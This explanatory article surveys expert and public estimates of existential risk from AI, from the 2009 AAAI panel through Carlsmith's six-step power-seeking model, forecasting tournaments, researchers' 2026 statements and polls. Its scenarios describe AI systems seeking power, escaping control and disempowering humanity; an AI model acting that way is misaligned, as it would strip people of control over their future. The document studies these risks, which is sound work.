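The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, convened the panel in 2008. Horvitz and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired the panel, and AAAI lists 25 panel members, including Andrew Ng and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar, which the chairs chose partly because the biologists had met there in 1975.

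*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported that the panel was sceptical overall about both an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control. One group of members suggested telling people outside the field that such radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. The panel still wanted more research on predicting how complex systems behave. It also recommended staying alert to criminals and hostile governments, which might one day use AI to study their targets and attack them in secret.

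The interim report contains no probabilities. The members seem to have been calm partly because of the pace of progress, which AI scientists openly called somewhat disappointing. About five years later, Selman's slides *Intelligence Explosion* described a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers. The main reason was that machines had at last begun to see and hear, so researchers could apply decades of work on planning and reasoning to the real world. Neural networks, which many researchers had given up on, had made this possible. The panel's experts were therefore poor guides to the next five years of their field, though this does not show that they were wrong about loss of control.

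### Dividing the danger among scenarios

Few surveys have asked experts to compare one route to catastrophe with another. In August 2020 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked 135 researchers at organizations working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The researchers had to assume that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and then estimate how likely it was that the catastrophe had taken each of these forms:

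1. A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
2. Several AI systems learn by accident to seek influence, and people lose all influence over the future (Christiano's "bang").
3. AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some of their influence (his "whimper").
4. People fight a catastrophic war that would not have happened without AI.
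5. Someone deliberately misuses AI, outside a war of that kind.

The median answer for each scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Respondents disagreed strongly. At least one respondent gave each scenario 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave three or more scenarios no more than 10% each. The median confidence rating was 2 on a scale from 0 (answering at random) to 6 (as sure as about the odds of a fair die roll).

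Adding up medians can also mislead. The first three scenarios all involve misaligned AI systems, and their medians add up to at most 37.5%, but the median respondent gave the three together 50%. To take a simple case, if three people each put 50% on a different one of the three scenarios and 0% on the other two, each scenario has a median of 0%, although everyone gives the three together 50%.

The scenario with a single hostile system is the closest to the films, and 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate of it since they started working in the field. Clarke and colleagues caution that respondents may only have come to expect something else to happen first. None of the five descriptions mentions consciousness, so respondents did not estimate the chance of a conscious revolt. The percentages apply only if a catastrophe happens, so someone who puts the overall risk at 10% and gives the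 hostile system 12.5% of it puts the chance of that scenario at 1.25%.

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* defined a catastrophe very broadly. In the discussion of the survey on the forum LessWrong, a reader pointed out that the definition would cover a nuclear war if a well-designed AI could have prevented it but nobody had built one. Clarke and his co-authors had meant to include such cases but agreed that the instructions should have made this clear.

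### What AI researchers worry about

The research group AI Impacts surveys a much broader population, people who have published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. In its 2023 survey, it asked them how concerned they were about 11 negative scenarios over the next 30 years, according to TIME (2024). It asked researchers similar questions in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports how many of them considered a scenario a substantial or extreme concern.

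| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 83% |
| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 77% |
| Dangerous groups get powerful tools such as engineered viruses; authoritarian rulers control their populations; inequality grows | 69% to 72% for each |
| A powerful AI has badly set goals | 46% |

How concerned researchers are about a scenario depends on how bad it would be as well as how likely it is. A researcher can be sure that deepfakes will do harm, because they already exist, and still think a misaligned machine would be far worse. The answers also depend on whether the question mentions extreme risks. Portfolio also cites an open question put to more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern.

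Experts on AI risk do not agree on a main danger either. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study in which 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 risks anonymously over three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. They judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so it did not have to involve deaths.

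In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 26.8% of the experts included weapons and cyberattacks among their three top concerns, 23.5% included the centralization of power, and 21.6% included dangerous capabilities in AI systems. Relying on AI too much or using it unsafely, which bears on gradual loss of control, ranked eighth among the top concerns but 20th in severity. Experts rated severity only in their own fields, whereas everyone could name any risk as a top concern, so part of the difference may come from people worrying about subjects they know less well.

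Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a smaller survey, in which the news site Cybernews collected answers from 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Most thought the major risks came from how people would use AI and from its effects on society. But 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible.

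### The most quoted survey question

AI Impacts also asks researchers how likely it is that progress in AI will wipe out humanity or leave it disempowered in a "similarly permanent and severe" way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in 2023 the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A few very high answers can produce a gap like this. For example, answers of 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60% would have the same median and mean.

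In December 2024 the median was 10%, double the earlier figure, while the mean was 18.3%, up only about two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from one popular answer to the next. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and analysed 1,580 replies. People who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply, though researchers who are hopeful about the field may also be overrepresented, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out. Employees of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to find people to invite.

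The question doesn't specify when or how the disaster would happen. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and regretted it for that reason. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he says that such vague notions distract people from urgent present problems. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern. Her reply is fair, but readers can't tell from the answers whether respondents had in mind a revolt, a war or a slow decline.

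The wording of a question can greatly change the answers. In the 2024 survey, researchers on average expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but did not expect every occupation to be automatable until 2098. The two questions are nearly equivalent, and AI Impacts cannot fully explain the 56-year gap. Because wording can affect forecasts this much, a difference of a few percentage points in an estimate of extinction should not count for much.

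*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered the extinction question. Their 10% estimate matches the latest human median, but it is hardly independent evidence, since the models learned from human writing that includes much discussion of such estimates.

### An estimate in six steps

In a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, divided one route to catastrophe into six steps. He estimated the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the six probabilities. Because he showed these steps, his overall estimate is easier to criticize.

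| Step | Probability, given the rows above | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070 people can affordably build very capable systems that make plans and understand their situation | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
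| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The AI systems in Carlsmith's scenario need situational awareness, but they don't have to be conscious or hate anyone. The precaution argument applies mainly to the fifth step, where he gave people a 60% chance of regaining control even after a trillion dollars of damage. Raising the two 40% figures to 60% would more than double his total, to about 12%. In 2022 he raised his estimate to over 10%.

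### Experts and superforecasters

People who study AI risk know the arguments well, but they probably chose the work because they already found those arguments persuasive. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought such experts together with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting ordinary events such as elections. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The two groups argued for months, with prizes for persuading each other, but their estimates hardly moved closer together.

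The superforecasters' record is a reason to take them seriously, but it comes from questions that resolved within months or a few years. Even their lower figure, a 0.38% chance of killing eight billion people, amounts to about 30 million deaths on average, which would justify considerable spending on precautions. Individual answers differed far more than the medians did. According to a reader's comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the middle 90% ranged from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero.

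In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked another panel about a catastrophe in which AI would kill more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two futures. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at intellectual and physical tasks.

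| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

People who disagree about the danger may therefore disagree mainly about the pace of progress. If the bottom row is right and these are the only two possible futures, the overall risk is 2.8% if rapid progress has a 10% chance and 8% if it has a 75% chance. Forecasters on both sides agreed that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt. Some expected, as Shah does, that smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

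The panel also forecast smaller events, which will let people check its judgment sooner. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage. The superforecasters' median was 70%, so they are not generally less worried than the experts. Both groups think that such an event, if it happens by 2050, has an even chance of coming by 2035.

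### Estimates from people in the field

Researchers who specialize in existential risk give much higher estimates. In February 2026 the organizers of a private summit on the subject asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. The 59 answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%. The organizers say the group was self-selected. One critic added that the organizers had invited people partly because they already shared a set of views.

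Self-selection can raise the estimates further. When researchers asked a version of the AI Impacts question to people arriving for a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the average answer was 50.5%, about three times the average among AI researchers in 2023.

Individual estimates became front-page news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), backed Coxon. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Hubinger as saying, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He also said Anthropic was trying its best, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill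 all humans'*. Hubinger has seen systems that outsiders haven't, but he did not publish a calculation that others could check.

The same week, Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. According to Infobae, in September he put this risk at 4% within one year and 15% within three, and called the figures personal judgments. They imply that he expected the yearly risk to rise. A constant risk of 4% a year would reach only about 11.5% after three years, so the second and third years must average nearly 6% each.

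In his November lectures, Christiano spoke of a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. Christiano and Wiblin also put the chance at "something like a coin flip", in his view, if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped the actual chance would be much lower and gave no timeframe for this estimate, so it doesn't update his 15%. He may still have become more pessimistic, since by then he thought sustained acceleration in AI research was more likely. If all of the 15% depended on that acceleration, raising the probability of acceleration from one half to two-thirds would raise the 15% to 20%.

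Christiano says that there is no "reference class" for a takeover, meaning a set of similar past cases from which to calculate a frequency, as insurers do for house fires. Hinton thinks a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade is not unreasonable, but adds that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

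Axios collected estimates as high as Yampolskiy's 99.99%. Musk has said about 20%, and Amodei 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome. LeCun thinks doom is "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI's abilities, has argued that extinction is very unlikely because people are resourceful and widely spread. He considers a lesser catastrophe much more likely. RAND's study of extinction gives some support to that distinction.

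### Why the same number can mean different things

| Who | What counts | Period and condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | About 5%, later over 10% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No deadline | 10% |
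| Summit on existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Before 2100 | 25% |
| Expert panel, mid-2026 | AI kills over 10% of people | By 2100, if progress is rapid | 10% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Human extinction | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | Within three years | 15% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | If developers go as fast as they can; no deadline | About 50% |

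The figures for groups are medians. Hubinger and the expert panel both give about 10%, but Hubinger is far more pessimistic because his estimate is for the death of everyone within a decade. The panel's estimate is for the death of a tenth of humanity at any time this century, assuming AI progresses rapidly.

Estimates of takeover and extinction can also seem to disagree more than they do. In the comments on the summit survey, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with Greenblatt's view that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of leading to human extinction within 300 years. Multiplying the two gives a chance of nearly 9% that both happen. Some people at the summit also distinguished extinction from loss of control. One put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment a significant possibility,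 and doubted that disempowerment would necessarily make the future bad.

### What the public thinks

In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53% said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). A larger share, 63%, thought AI was likely to become too advanced for people to control. Some of the public therefore seem to expect humanity to lose control of AI but survive.

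In September 2026, days after Coxon's resignation, the research firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The combined 63% can't be compared directly with YouGov's 53%, because a person can see a moderate risk of something without thinking it likely.

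Verbal answers like these are hard to convert into probabilities. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that AI would cause an event that killed 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by 2050, the public's median estimate was 35% and the experts' was 62%. Human extinction caused by AI would count as such an event, so its probability by 2050 should be no higher. Some people who call extinction "somewhat likely" may mean a chance of one in ten, or may expect it only after 2050.

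The public is more pessimistic than experts about AI in general. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults.

These polls don't show which scenario people fear most. Respondents who think AI will destroy humanity may be picturing Skynet, an engineered virus or a war, and none of the reported questions were about whether the machines would be conscious. The fear doesn't stop people from using AI. In the YouGov poll, 85% of those who had tried chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. But the fear seems to affect what people want from governments and companies, since 48% in the Politico poll favoured pausing AI development and 31% wanted it to continue unabated.
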